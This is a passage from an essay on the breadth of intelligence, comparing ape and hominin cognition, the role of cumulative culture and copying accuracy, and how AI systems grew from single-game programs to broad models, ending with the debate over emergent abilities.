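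Much of the children's lead over the chimpanzees in the social score comes from a single task. The score is the average of three scales, for social learning, communication and understanding other minds. The social learning scale has only one task, with three trials, in which participants watched someone solve a problem and then tried it themselves. Without that scale, the children would average about 68% and the chimpanzees about 48%, so the children's lead would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20. That is still substantial, but the part of the lead that depends on copying is the most relevant to breadth, because an animal that can learn from demonstrations can acquire many skills it would never discover on its own.

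The physical scores may also hide differences, because guesses would often be right on most of the physical tasks. Suppose one group knows the answer on 60% of trials, another knows it on 20%, and both choose at random between two cups the rest of the time. They would score 80% and 60%, which halves the apparent difference. The children also did better than the apes on the three causal tasks that required them to judge something before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

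Two other features of the study limit what it shows about breadth. A human experimenter ran all the tests, which could have favoured the children, although earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes do better with a partner of their own species. More importantly, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and still developing rapidly, so equal scores are consistent with a large difference in what the two species can eventually learn.

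### A difference in kind or in degree

Charles Darwin thought that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that he was wrong. They accept that animals learn well about things they can perceive, but think that only humans can reason about relations between relations. For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues think that the same ability underlies human skill at language, logic and explaining events by unseen causes, and that neither language nor culture alone can explain it.

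Their best evidence comes from tests that animals seem to pass. In one common test, an animal that sees a pair of identical objects, AA, must choose BB over CD. If it sees a mismatched pair, EF, it must choose GH over JJ. Animals from several species have succeeded, including chimpanzees, three orangutans and a gorilla. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can do this without any concept of sameness, by judging how much variety each pair contains and choosing the one with a similar amount.

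Entropy, a standard measure of variety, makes this explanation testable. A picture with *n* different icons, each appearing once, has an entropy of log₂ *n* bits, so sixteen different icons give 4 bits and two give 1. Any number of identical icons gives 0. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find "different" much harder to recognise with two icons than with sixteen, but "same" no harder. Joël Fagot and colleagues had found this pattern in two baboons. When the number of icons in the sample fell from sixteen to two, the baboons dropped to chance on "different" trials but did as well as before on "same" trials. The change barely affected two people who took the same test.

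This is good evidence about how those baboons solved the task, but it does not establish a difference in kind between humans and all other animals. Two baboons are a very small sample, and apes can pass when the test uses pairs of objects. People are also somewhat sensitive to variety in such tests, though most still treat "same" as a separate category. Penn and colleagues describe the discontinuity as a difference in how closely minds approximate a system that manipulates symbols by rules, which allows for a mind halfway between an ape's and a person's.

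Most of the published replies opposed them. Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds*, notes that several commentators cited flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. The psychologist Edward Wasserman objected that nobody yet knows which early experiences give children their relational thinking, and suggested in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) that animals given the same experiences might do better. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted*, asks whether external symbols, such as words, produce the difference. These objections matter because breadth includes what a mind can learn. Testing an ape that has had little relevant teaching can underestimate its breadth, just as an arithmetic test would underestimate the breadth of a person who had never been to school.

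Research since then has found abilities in apes that many people had thought were uniquely human. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees conflicting clues about which box held food. A weak clue might be the sound of a treat rattling in a shaken box, and a strong clue might be the sight of the treat itself (404 Media, *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*). The chimpanzees changed their choice when the new evidence was stronger than the old, and usually kept it when the new evidence was weaker.

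In a further version, presented in 2026, chimpanzees first chose a box because it rattled. The experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch to the other box after seeing the stone. The stone showed only that the rattle was a poor reason to expect food in the first box. This looks like reasoning about the relation between a clue and its cause, which Penn and colleagues thought was beyond apes. Penn and colleagues could answer that the chimpanzees merely associate stones with the absence of food, but a single learned association is a less convincing explanation because the same pattern appeared with visual clues.

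Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025) identified four ways in which wild bonobos combine calls. In one, the meaning is just the sum of the parts, as in "tall baker", which means someone who is tall and is also a baker. In the other three, one part changes the meaning of the other, as in "bad baker", which means someone who is bad at baking but may be good at everything else. Every type of call appeared in at least one combination.

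*Bonobos combine calls*, a paper from the University of Zurich, infers that the common ancestor of humans and bonobos already combined calls extensively. If so, one ingredient of language is much older than humans. The finding narrows the difference between the abilities apes and humans start from, but humans can still express vastly more. Bonobos have four kinds of call combination, far fewer than the grammar of any human language allows, and they have not used them to give instructions, such as how to build a fire.

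The evidence favours a large difference in degree between apes and humans, and some abilities may be much weaker in apes than Darwin supposed. It does not rule out a threshold, because apes could have a weak form of relational reasoning whose usefulness rises sharply once it is reliable enough to apply to its own results.

### Animals that are already partly general

Both sides of that debate can agree that apes are not narrow. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* describes chimpanzees in Japan that learned to touch the Arabic numerals from 1 to 19 in order on a screen. No wild chimpanzee has needed to do this, so the animals must have used abilities that evolved for other purposes. The training took a great deal of human effort, and it remains unclear how well the chimpanzees understand numbers. Still, they learned the task, whereas a chess program could not learn anything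 so different from chess.

Monkeys and birds show similar flexibility. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave Herrmann's tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a comparable result for ravens. These animals can deal with space, quantity, causes and companions, so they are partly general by the definition used here.

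The same results raise doubts about the tests. A macaque has about 6.4 billion neurons and a great ape several times as many, yet their scores are similar. Either the extra neurons add little to these abilities, or the tasks are too easy or too noisy to detect what they add. If the second explanation is right, equal scores on the physical tasks are weaker evidence that children and chimpanzees have equal physical reasoning abilities.

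Psychologists have also looked for general ability by studying differences between individuals. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and a single statistical factor, *g*, accounts for about 40% of the variation in their scores. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) cites experiments in which a similar factor explained 38–43% of the variation among mice on five learning tasks. Most birds tested so far show a similar pattern, though it took two factors to explain the scores of song sparrows. Results for primates are also mixed. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009) reports a general factor in tamarins, which are small monkeys, but *A Modular Mind* (2012), which analyses data on individuals from seven primate species, concludes that the primate mind consists at least partly of specialised abilities that evolved separately.

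These studies are weaker evidence of breadth than the name suggests. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population, not how general any individual is. If every member of a species could do the same thousand tasks equally well, there would be no *g*, because individuals wouldn't differ, even though each animal would be very broad. A species that could do only five tasks might still have a strong *g* if some individuals were healthier or more alert than others and so did better on all five.

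Comparisons between species avoid part of this problem. In a combined analysis of earlier studies, primate genera that did well on some tasks also tended to do well on others. This suggests that a wide set of abilities improved together as primates evolved. It is still uncertain whether one mechanism caused this. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* notes that the correlations between species might come from unrelated sources, and *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* suggests that animals may rely more on simple association in such tests while people look for rules.

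### The extinct relatives

Psychologists can test only living species, and every hominin except *Homo sapiens* is extinct. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), psychologist Thomas Suddendorf's reply to Penn and colleagues, argues that this is the real reason human and animal minds appear discontinuous. Suddendorf also considers it premature to attribute the whole difference to one trait.

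Extinction makes the difference between humans and other apes look larger. Humans and chimpanzees have each evolved separately for about six million years, so about twelve million years of change lie between them. Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, split from our line roughly 600,000 years ago. If they and *Homo erectus* had survived, only about 1.2 million years of change would separate us from our nearest living relative. The difference would look much smaller, although human evolution would have been exactly the same.

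Stone tools are the best remaining evidence of what these relatives could do. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make tools from the past 3.3 million years (ASU News, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). They compared these with the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, the attempts of inexperienced people, and stones broken at random. The table combines their counts with the tools and species described in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) and typical brain volumes from *A Brain for Speech* and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

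| Years ago | Steps per tool | Examples of new technology | Main hominins | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 1–6 | Sharp flakes struck from stones | Australopiths and early *Homo* | About 450–500 ml in australopiths |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4–7 | Hand-axes, shaped bone tools, fire | *Homo erectus* | Over 1,000 ml in late members |
| Since 600,000 | 5–18 | Wooden spears and structures, stone cores prepared in advance | Neanderthals, *Homo sapiens* and their near relatives | About 1,350–1,500 ml |

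The oldest tools were no more complex than those that apes and untrained people can make. *Homo erectus* made slightly more complex tools, and complexity then increased rapidly after about 600,000 years ago. Later tools included stone points attached to wooden shafts, which require several materials and are hard to learn to make just by watching. Paige and Perreault think this growing complexity may have begun before Neanderthals and modern humans diverged, in which case Neanderthals would have shared much of what made it possible.

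The timing of changes in tools roughly matches Gingerich's account of brain growth. Hand-axes appeared during the first burst of growth, tool complexity changed little during the long pause, and it rose quickly soon after the second burst began. This suggests that brains and technology affected each other, though the match is too rough to show which changed first. Key describes several ways this could happen. For example, better tools could provide richer food, which could support a larger brain that could learn more complex techniques.

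The link between brain size and skill also has exceptions. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin from the Indonesian island of Flores, lived between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. Its brain was about 430 ml, close to a chimpanzee's, but the species made sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, another late hominin, had a brain of 465 to 610 ml, and archaeologists have not yet linked it to any tools. If the tools found on Flores are a fair sign of ability, the organisation of the brain had changed in ways that cannot be inferred from its size.

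The count of steps is also an imperfect measure of breadth of ability. It records the most complex stone techniques that survived, but not skill at tracking animals, caring for children or persuading rivals. Wood and hide usually rot, so early technology may have been richer than the surviving tools suggest. A group able to make complex tools may also not make them because nobody has invented them yet. The increase after 600,000 years ago could therefore reflect a wider range of abilities in each person, a larger stock of inherited techniques, or both.

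### Consequences for the three claims

Human evolution is a poor counterexample to the claim that AI must be partly general before it is as general as humans, because the hominins between apes and modern humans made tools of intermediate complexity. This holds even if Penn and colleagues are right about relational reasoning. Some hominin would then have been the first to cross a threshold, but its parents would still have been able to find food, make tools and live in groups.

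Ravens and macaques, like crows and octopuses, give some support to the claim that partly general AI will probably come before AI as general as humans. Brain scaling adds a new reason, because it suggests that a weaker version of a humanlike design may just be a smaller one. If the same is true of AI, developers who build small systems before large ones will tend to build partly general systems along the way, even without aiming to. But the scaling rules for primate brains do not show that AI systems will scale similarly.

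Human evolution gives more mixed support to the claim that partly general AI systems will be useful as a warning. Intermediate hominins existed for long enough that an observer could have studied them. But for about 2.7 million of the last 3.3 million years, their stone tools stayed within or close to what apes and untrained people can make, so an observer who looked only at their technology would have had little reason to expect what came next. Testing their minds directly might have given earlier warning, but only if the tests were sensitive enough, and Herrmann's tasks, for example, barely distinguish macaques from apes.

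The same record does not show whether the last stage was a jump in the breadth of what individuals could do. The tools and brain volumes are consistent with a fairly sudden improvement in relational reasoning about 600,000 years ago, but also with a slow improvement in copying and teaching that let techniques build up faster than each generation lost them. Deciding between them requires evidence about how much a human mind can do without the knowledge of earlier generations.

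## How much of human breadth comes from culture

Because nobody can raise children without culture to see what their minds would do unaided, some of the best evidence comes from adults who ended up in places where survival depended on knowledge they had never learned from others. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, argues from such cases that people owe their success mainly to learning from one another. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that humans are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, but they think nobody is nearly clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one forager habitat.

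Their main opponents include the psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who argue that humans have an "improvisational intelligence". In their view, people invent the tools and traps they need by reasoning about causes and effects, and learning from others mostly spreads the effort of inventing across many people.

### Arctic explorers and lost kayaks

In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out with two ships to find the North West Passage. Boyd and colleagues call it the best-equipped expedition in the history of British polar exploration, with a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead poisoning. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. They wore tailored caribou skins, burned seal fat in stone lamps and speared seals at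 breathing holes in the ice. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test of human ingenuity than sick sailors in a large party, because they were already experts at living in the Arctic. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows, but could not work out how to make them again. For about forty years they went without these tools and had no efficient way to catch the fish that filled their streams. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862, the Polar Inuit took up the lost tools at once.

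These cases are strong evidence that what people can do at a given time depends heavily on inherited knowledge. They are much weaker evidence about breadth, which also includes what a person can quickly learn. Amundsen's crew could not hunt seals when they arrived, but they could learn to, and the Polar Inuit could still learn to build kayaks during the decades when none of them knew how. Culture supplied the knowledge, but each person had the ability to absorb it, whereas a chimpanzee could have spent its whole life among the Netsilik without learning to sew a parka.

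Culture also affects how easily people learn. In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that people inherit "thinking tools" such as counting systems and fractions. Someone who has never learned to count cannot quickly learn bookkeeping. Henrich and Muthukrishna also argue that the brain grew by about 56 billion neurons over roughly two million years mainly because larger brains could learn more from other people. If so, culture shaped the brains that learn from it, and no one can give it a fixed percentage of the credit for human breadth.

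People can even inherit techniques that none of them understand. Bitter cassava, a root crop, contains cyanide, and South American peoples make it safe through a long series of steps. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Henrich explains that a quick rinse improves the taste but leaves enough cyanide to build up in the body over time. Cooks who skipped the steps that seemed pointless would harm their families without knowing why. He suggests that the full method spread because people copied families who were healthier and had more children.

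Children seem well suited to learning such techniques. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some unnecessary actions, children copy every action, while chimpanzees skip most of the unnecessary ones. Chimpanzees do better on the box, but copying every step is more useful for preparing cassava.

### Vinding's argument against the chimpanzee comparison

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding draws on the importance of culture to argue against the common claim that advanced AI will be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees. He argues that people today differ from chimpanzees in two large ways: they have language that can express abstract ideas, and they keep improving the technology of earlier generations. He regards both as steps from zero to one, which can happen only once. Physicists can learn to predict the motion of the planets more accurately, for example, but nobody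 can repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

He also argues that most of this change came long after the split from chimpanzees, through culture more than through changes in individual brains. He concludes that people who rely on the comparison will overestimate the chance that a single AI suddenly pulls far ahead.

This is a good argument about technological power but a weaker one about breadth because, as Vinding himself notes, any educated person can learn a good deal of physics and no chimpanzee can. He lists three traits of individual humans that made culture possible: they can learn language, they are strongly inclined to learn from others, and they cooperate closely within their groups. Those traits still need an explanation, and they could have appeared gradually or suddenly. An AI might also still have to take a step that humanity can take only once.

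### How small gains in copying add up

A small difference between individuals can have a large effect when a whole population depends on it. In the simplest case, one person in each generation tries to teach a skill to one learner, who succeeds in learning it with probability *p*. Let *E* be the expected number of attempts up to and including the first failure. There is always one attempt, and with probability *p* it succeeds and the process starts again. So *E* = 1 + *pE*, which gives *E* = 1/(1 − *p*).

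In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gives the example of a skill that lasts ten attempts on average if learners succeed 90% of the time, and twenty if they succeed 95% of the time.

Extra learners strengthen the effect. If three people try to learn the skill in each generation, and any one of them can pass it on, the skill disappears only when all three fail. If they fail independently, the expected number of generations is 1/(1 − *p*)³.

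| Chance that each learner succeeds | Generations with one learner | Generations with three learners |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The longer a skill lasts, the more time people have to improve it or combine it with others. Suppose that in each generation people lose the skills they fail to copy but create new ones from old ones, adding 7% to the total. With 90% copying, the stock shrinks by 3% per generation and falls to about 5% of its original size after a hundred generations. With 95% copying, it grows by 2% per generation and reaches about seven times its original size over the same period. The mathematics is the same as in Yudkowsky's reactor, but here the population crosses the critical point, even though each person has become only slightly better at copying.

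Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a computer simulation to study a richer version. Each simulated group started with two of the ten simple skills it could invent from scratch. In each of the 5,000 events that followed, the group invented a skill, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of these events and measured how many skills each group had and how complex and useful they were.

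Complex culture built up only when losses made up at most half of all events, and it increased greatly when that share fell from 50% to 40%. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in the overall measure of cumulative culture. The rate of combination explained 30%, and the rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect.

The threshold of one half follows from the design of the main simulation. Every event either adds a skill or removes one, so a group's stock of skills can keep growing only if additions outnumber losses. When Lewis and Laland let the rates vary independently, loss still mattered most. A more serious limitation is that they used the loss rate as a proxy for copying accuracy, because nobody had measured how accurately different species copy. The simulation shows that a modest improvement in copying could have started cumulative culture, but it can't show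 that this happened.

### Why cumulative culture is rare

If slightly better copying is so valuable, it is puzzling that other animals have not evolved it. Boyd and Richerson (1996) found in two models that the abilities needed for cumulative culture are much harder to evolve when rare than to keep once common. The first good copier in a group would find little worth copying, so it would usually do better to use its energy-intensive brain tissue to solve problems for itself.

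The simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) suggests how large this barrier is. When learning from others was already widespread, it persisted and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions, as long as copying was more than about 85% accurate. When most individuals began by learning alone, which is more plausible for early hominins, copying had to be nearly perfect for this to happen. The exact figures depend on the model, which the researchers designed to make social learning difficult.

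Henrich told Patel how human ancestors might have got past the barrier two or three million years ago. The climate was changing too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough for parents' knowledge to remain useful. The ancestors already had hands that could use tools. They may also have lived in large groups for protection from predators, which would have made it more likely that someone nearby was doing something worth copying. This account is speculative, but it explains how a species could gain a great deal from culture without first acquiring a new kind of reasoning.

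Individual ability could matter too. A more recent modelling paper, *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026), finds that animals learn from each other reliably only when their mental ability is intermediate relative to the problems they face. The least capable animals give their companions nothing reliable to copy, and the most capable don't need to copy. So a species may have to be fairly clever before culture is useful to it.

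An AI trained on human writing does not face this barrier, which fits Pope's view that culture caused a jump AI will not repeat.

### Testing group size and teaching

Psychologists have tried to reproduce cumulative culture in the laboratory. In a typical experiment, volunteers take turns making a paper aeroplane, a basket or a stone hand-axe, and each learns from the people before. The experimenters measure whether the products improve over successive turns. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) concludes that improvement is more likely when people can teach or talk to each other, when groups are larger, and when group members are only partly connected.

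The volunteers do not need to understand why their changes help. In one of these experiments, they made a wheel faster over several generations without learning the physics behind it. According to the review, people only have to copy the more successful solutions. Henrich thinks the cassava method developed this way.

Comparisons with other species also suggest that teaching matters. Lewis and Laland cite an experiment in which children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys worked on a puzzle with several stages. The children who reached the later stages tended to have received spoken instruction and imitated others, but the chimpanzees and capuchins showed no such pattern.

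Evidence about group size also comes from outside the laboratory. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a study by Winkler and colleagues of American patents and census records from 1880 to 1940. Counties with more people produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger where residents' surnames were more varied, which the researchers used as a sign of different backgrounds and occupations. People with the same surname also produced more patents if they lived in a more diverse county. Inventive people may have moved to such places, so the researchers also looked at immigration caused by accidents such as famines and the routes of new railways.

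Bigger and better-connected populations do not always invent more. If everyone is in close contact, an early solution can spread so widely that nobody develops a better one. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which were over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 but almost disappeared after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908.

All these experiments and records involve people who already had language and had spent years learning from others. They show how quickly a stock of knowledge can grow once people can use it, but little about where that ability came from. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015) also cautions that even if accurate copying would be the best way to preserve a tradition, something else may in fact preserve it. It still treats accurate copying as important in some areas, such as technologies whose workings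 learners cannot see.

### Chimpanzees and bumblebees

Many researchers have argued that only humans can learn from others what they could not invent for themselves. According to the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, each ape reinvents its group's techniques, and its companions only draw its attention to the right place or object. Supporters point to captive apes that worked out nut cracking and other techniques used by wild apes without having seen them done. The review *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* (2020) describes an experiment in which some chimpanzees eventually discovered a complex way to use tools without being shown.

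Two experiments published in March 2024 challenge the idea that this ability is uniquely human. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) tested 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and push the drawer back. None managed this in three months, although there were about 75 balls near each box.

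The researchers then trained one female from each group and let the others watch. Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned to work the box. All of them had seen at least nine successful attempts from close by, and those who had seen more tended to learn sooner. But one chimpanzee watched 289 successes and never got the peanuts. The two-year-olds in Herrmann's study copied far more readily, although their tasks were different.

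Thieves took most of the video from the first three months, so the evidence that the chimpanzees had tried hard on their own rests partly on the researchers' memory. The researchers also could not tell whether the 14 chimpanzees copied the actions or only learned which objects mattered. An earlier study at the same sanctuary, *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023), tested six ways of showing four chimpanzees how to make and use stone flakes, and none of them learned. Four animals are too few to prove that chimpanzees can't learn this, but the result suggests that they learn some techniques much less easily than others.

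The other experiment, reported in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), used a box that a bumblebee could open only by pushing a blue tab out of the way and then pushing a red one. Sugar water was behind the red tab, but moving the blue one brought no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily putting a reward under the blue tab as well. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps after foraging alongside a demonstrator for at most about 13 hours.

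All five bees that succeeded had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. The five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes all failed. A bee that walked close behind a squeezing demonstrator would make much the same movements, so it could learn the sequence without being able to imitate in general. The result is good evidence that a bee can learn from another bee what it is very unlikely to discover alone, but weak evidence that bees can copy as broadly as a child can.

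Pigeons can improve a tradition. Pairs of homing pigeons found more efficient routes when experimenters kept replacing one bird with a newcomer. However, *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) reproduced this improvement with simulated navigators that had no sophisticated thought or communication. One pigeon could also in principle have found the final route alone, whereas one person could not have invented the kayak alone.

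Being able to learn from others what is too hard to invent alone is not enough to produce humanlike culture. One possible reason wild bumblebees don't accumulate knowledge is that their colonies usually last only a year, and the young queens that survive have had little chance to learn from experienced workers. Humans combine copying with long lives, language, teaching and large networks. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) proposes that this combination developed in steps as hominins became hunter-gatherers who moved between camps and cooperated with people outside their families.

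### Two readings of the evidence

On the first reading, human breadth comes largely from the shared stock of knowledge. Individual minds needed only modest improvements to start using it, and the stock then grew until each person could learn far more than their ancestors could. Henrich told Patel that the people who spread across Eurasia from about 70,000 years ago may have been individually less able than Neanderthals, who had larger brains, but may have had better institutions and better contact between groups. If this reading is right, AI trained on human text should become partly general early, because text covers so many fields, and then broaden as its training data does, as Pope expects.

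On the second reading, the ability to use and extend culture is the trait that appeared late and mattered most. Access to human knowledge would not give a chimpanzee human abilities. The ability to use and extend culture may itself have improved gradually, but it is a feature of the mind rather than of accumulated knowledge. An AI could therefore contain a great deal of human knowledge and still be only partly general, because it was poor at learning new skills or improving on what it had been taught. A later improvement in that ability could quickly make the AI more general.

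The anthropologist Alan Rogers found a result about copying that shows why using culture is different from extending it. Henrich and McElreath explain in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* that copiers do well while they are rare, because they avoid trial and error. As they become common, more of them copy other copiers, and their knowledge goes out of date when the environment changes. Eventually the population is no better off than one in which nobody copies. Copying makes a species more adaptable only if it also lets skills accumulate or makes individual learning more efficient. An AI could likewise become very broad by absorbing human knowledge while people still made all the new discoveries.

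Both readings can be partly right, and human evidence does not distinguish them well because every normal person has both a human brain and a human upbringing. The most direct animal test would be to give young apes years of skilled human teaching. If breadth comes mostly from the stock of knowledge, the apes should learn a much wider range of tasks than wild apes do. If they still needed dozens of demonstrations for each new skill, that would favour the second reading.

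AI allows cleaner tests, because developers can change the learner and the knowledge separately. They could train very different systems on the same text. If the systems ended up about equally broad, most of that breadth would have come from the text. They could also remove every document about some field from the training data and then give the trained system a textbook on it. The first reading predicts that the system will do badly unless it has already learned closely related fields, whereas a system with the ability described in the second reading should learn the new field about as easily as a student does.

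Testing whether AI can extend culture would take several generations of systems. Each would learn only from the records left by the one before, and would work on problems it could check by experiment or proof. If skills faded from one generation to the next, the systems would still depend on people for new knowledge, however broad the first one was. If skills accumulated, a small improvement in learning or checking could make them accumulate much faster, as happens when copying improves from 90% to 95%.

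## How breadth has grown in AI systems so far

The breadth of AI systems is better documented than that of extinct hominins, because researchers can test each new system on many tasks and publish the scores. The record covers only about three decades, and researchers used different tests for different generations of systems, but it shows roughly when single systems began to do many things.

### From one game to hundreds of tasks

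In 1997 Deep Blue could play only chess. In 2015 DeepMind described DQN, a program that learned Atari video games from the screen image and the score. DQN reached over three quarters of a professional tester's score on more than half of 49 games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the result was 49 narrow systems that shared one flexible learning method. Two years later, AlphaZero had a broader learning method than earlier systems, but it also used separate networks for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. This counts against a suggestion AI Impacts had heard that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability of a single system to play several games.

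OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. OpenAI trained it on text from about eight million web pages. With no further training, it beat the best published results on seven of eight datasets that test how well a model predicts text. It could also answer questions about a passage, summarise articles and translate, although it translated far worse than systems built for translation.

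GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI tested it on more than two dozen language datasets. It got every two-digit addition right, but only 80% of three-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network of 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It scored more than half as well as an expert on over 450 of 604 tasks, but it had learned these tasks by imitating experts. When DeepMind left the Atari game Boxing out of training, the other tasks did not seem to help Gato learn it. So although Gato could do more tasks than GPT-3 by this count, GPT-3 was better evidence of generalisation.

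By late 2026 one model could do useful work in many fields. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September:

| Test | Kind of task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and system administration | 57.9% |
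| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks across several applications | 41.4% |

Astra did not improve on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at everything. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its general index. Astra ranked lower than Sol had on a test of work from 44 occupations, and did worse at customer support and at reasoning over long documents.

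Some of the most ambitious work of the period also came from more than one system. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that the company had then used Astra to formalise and check it. AGI Society points out that a joint result from several systems does not show what any one of them can do.

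### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

This history has gaps of a year or more between models, so it cannot show whether breadth grows smoothly as networks get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues compared models of different sizes in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and found many abilities that seemed to appear abruptly. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models.

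In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training used about 2 × 10²² operations, and then rose well above chance. The most relevant example for breadth is MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects from mathematics to law. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. If that jump reflected understanding, it would be a sudden gain in dozens of fields at once.

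In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an answer needs ten correct tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, the chance of a fully correct answer is *p*¹⁰.

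| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model gets three more tokens right on average, but its chance of a perfect answer rises by only 11 percentage points. As *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.99, it gains fewer than two correct tokens on average, but its chance of a perfect answer rises by 80 points. Counting only perfect answers therefore makes steady improvement in the number of correct tokens look like a sudden new ability.

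Small tests make the effect stronger. With *p* at 0.5, a model that takes a test of 100 questions has a 91% chance of getting none fully right, so it looks unable to do the task at all. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models more arithmetic questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

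Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They found that on six tasks where small models seemed to make no progress, the models were assigning steadily higher probability to the right answers. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei still defends strict scoring, because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. Wei also cites tasks where performance jumps even when the scoring gives partial credit.

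Whether a smooth measure gives warning of a jump depends mostly on whether anyone can use it to predict the jump. Wei notes that developers could predict GPT-4's average error at guessing text from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but could not predict some of its other behaviour even from models trained with half. A steady trend gives little warning if nobody measures it, or if nobody can tell which useful abilities it will bring.

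### Real transitions during training

Later research supports parts of both positions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), concludes that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not all.

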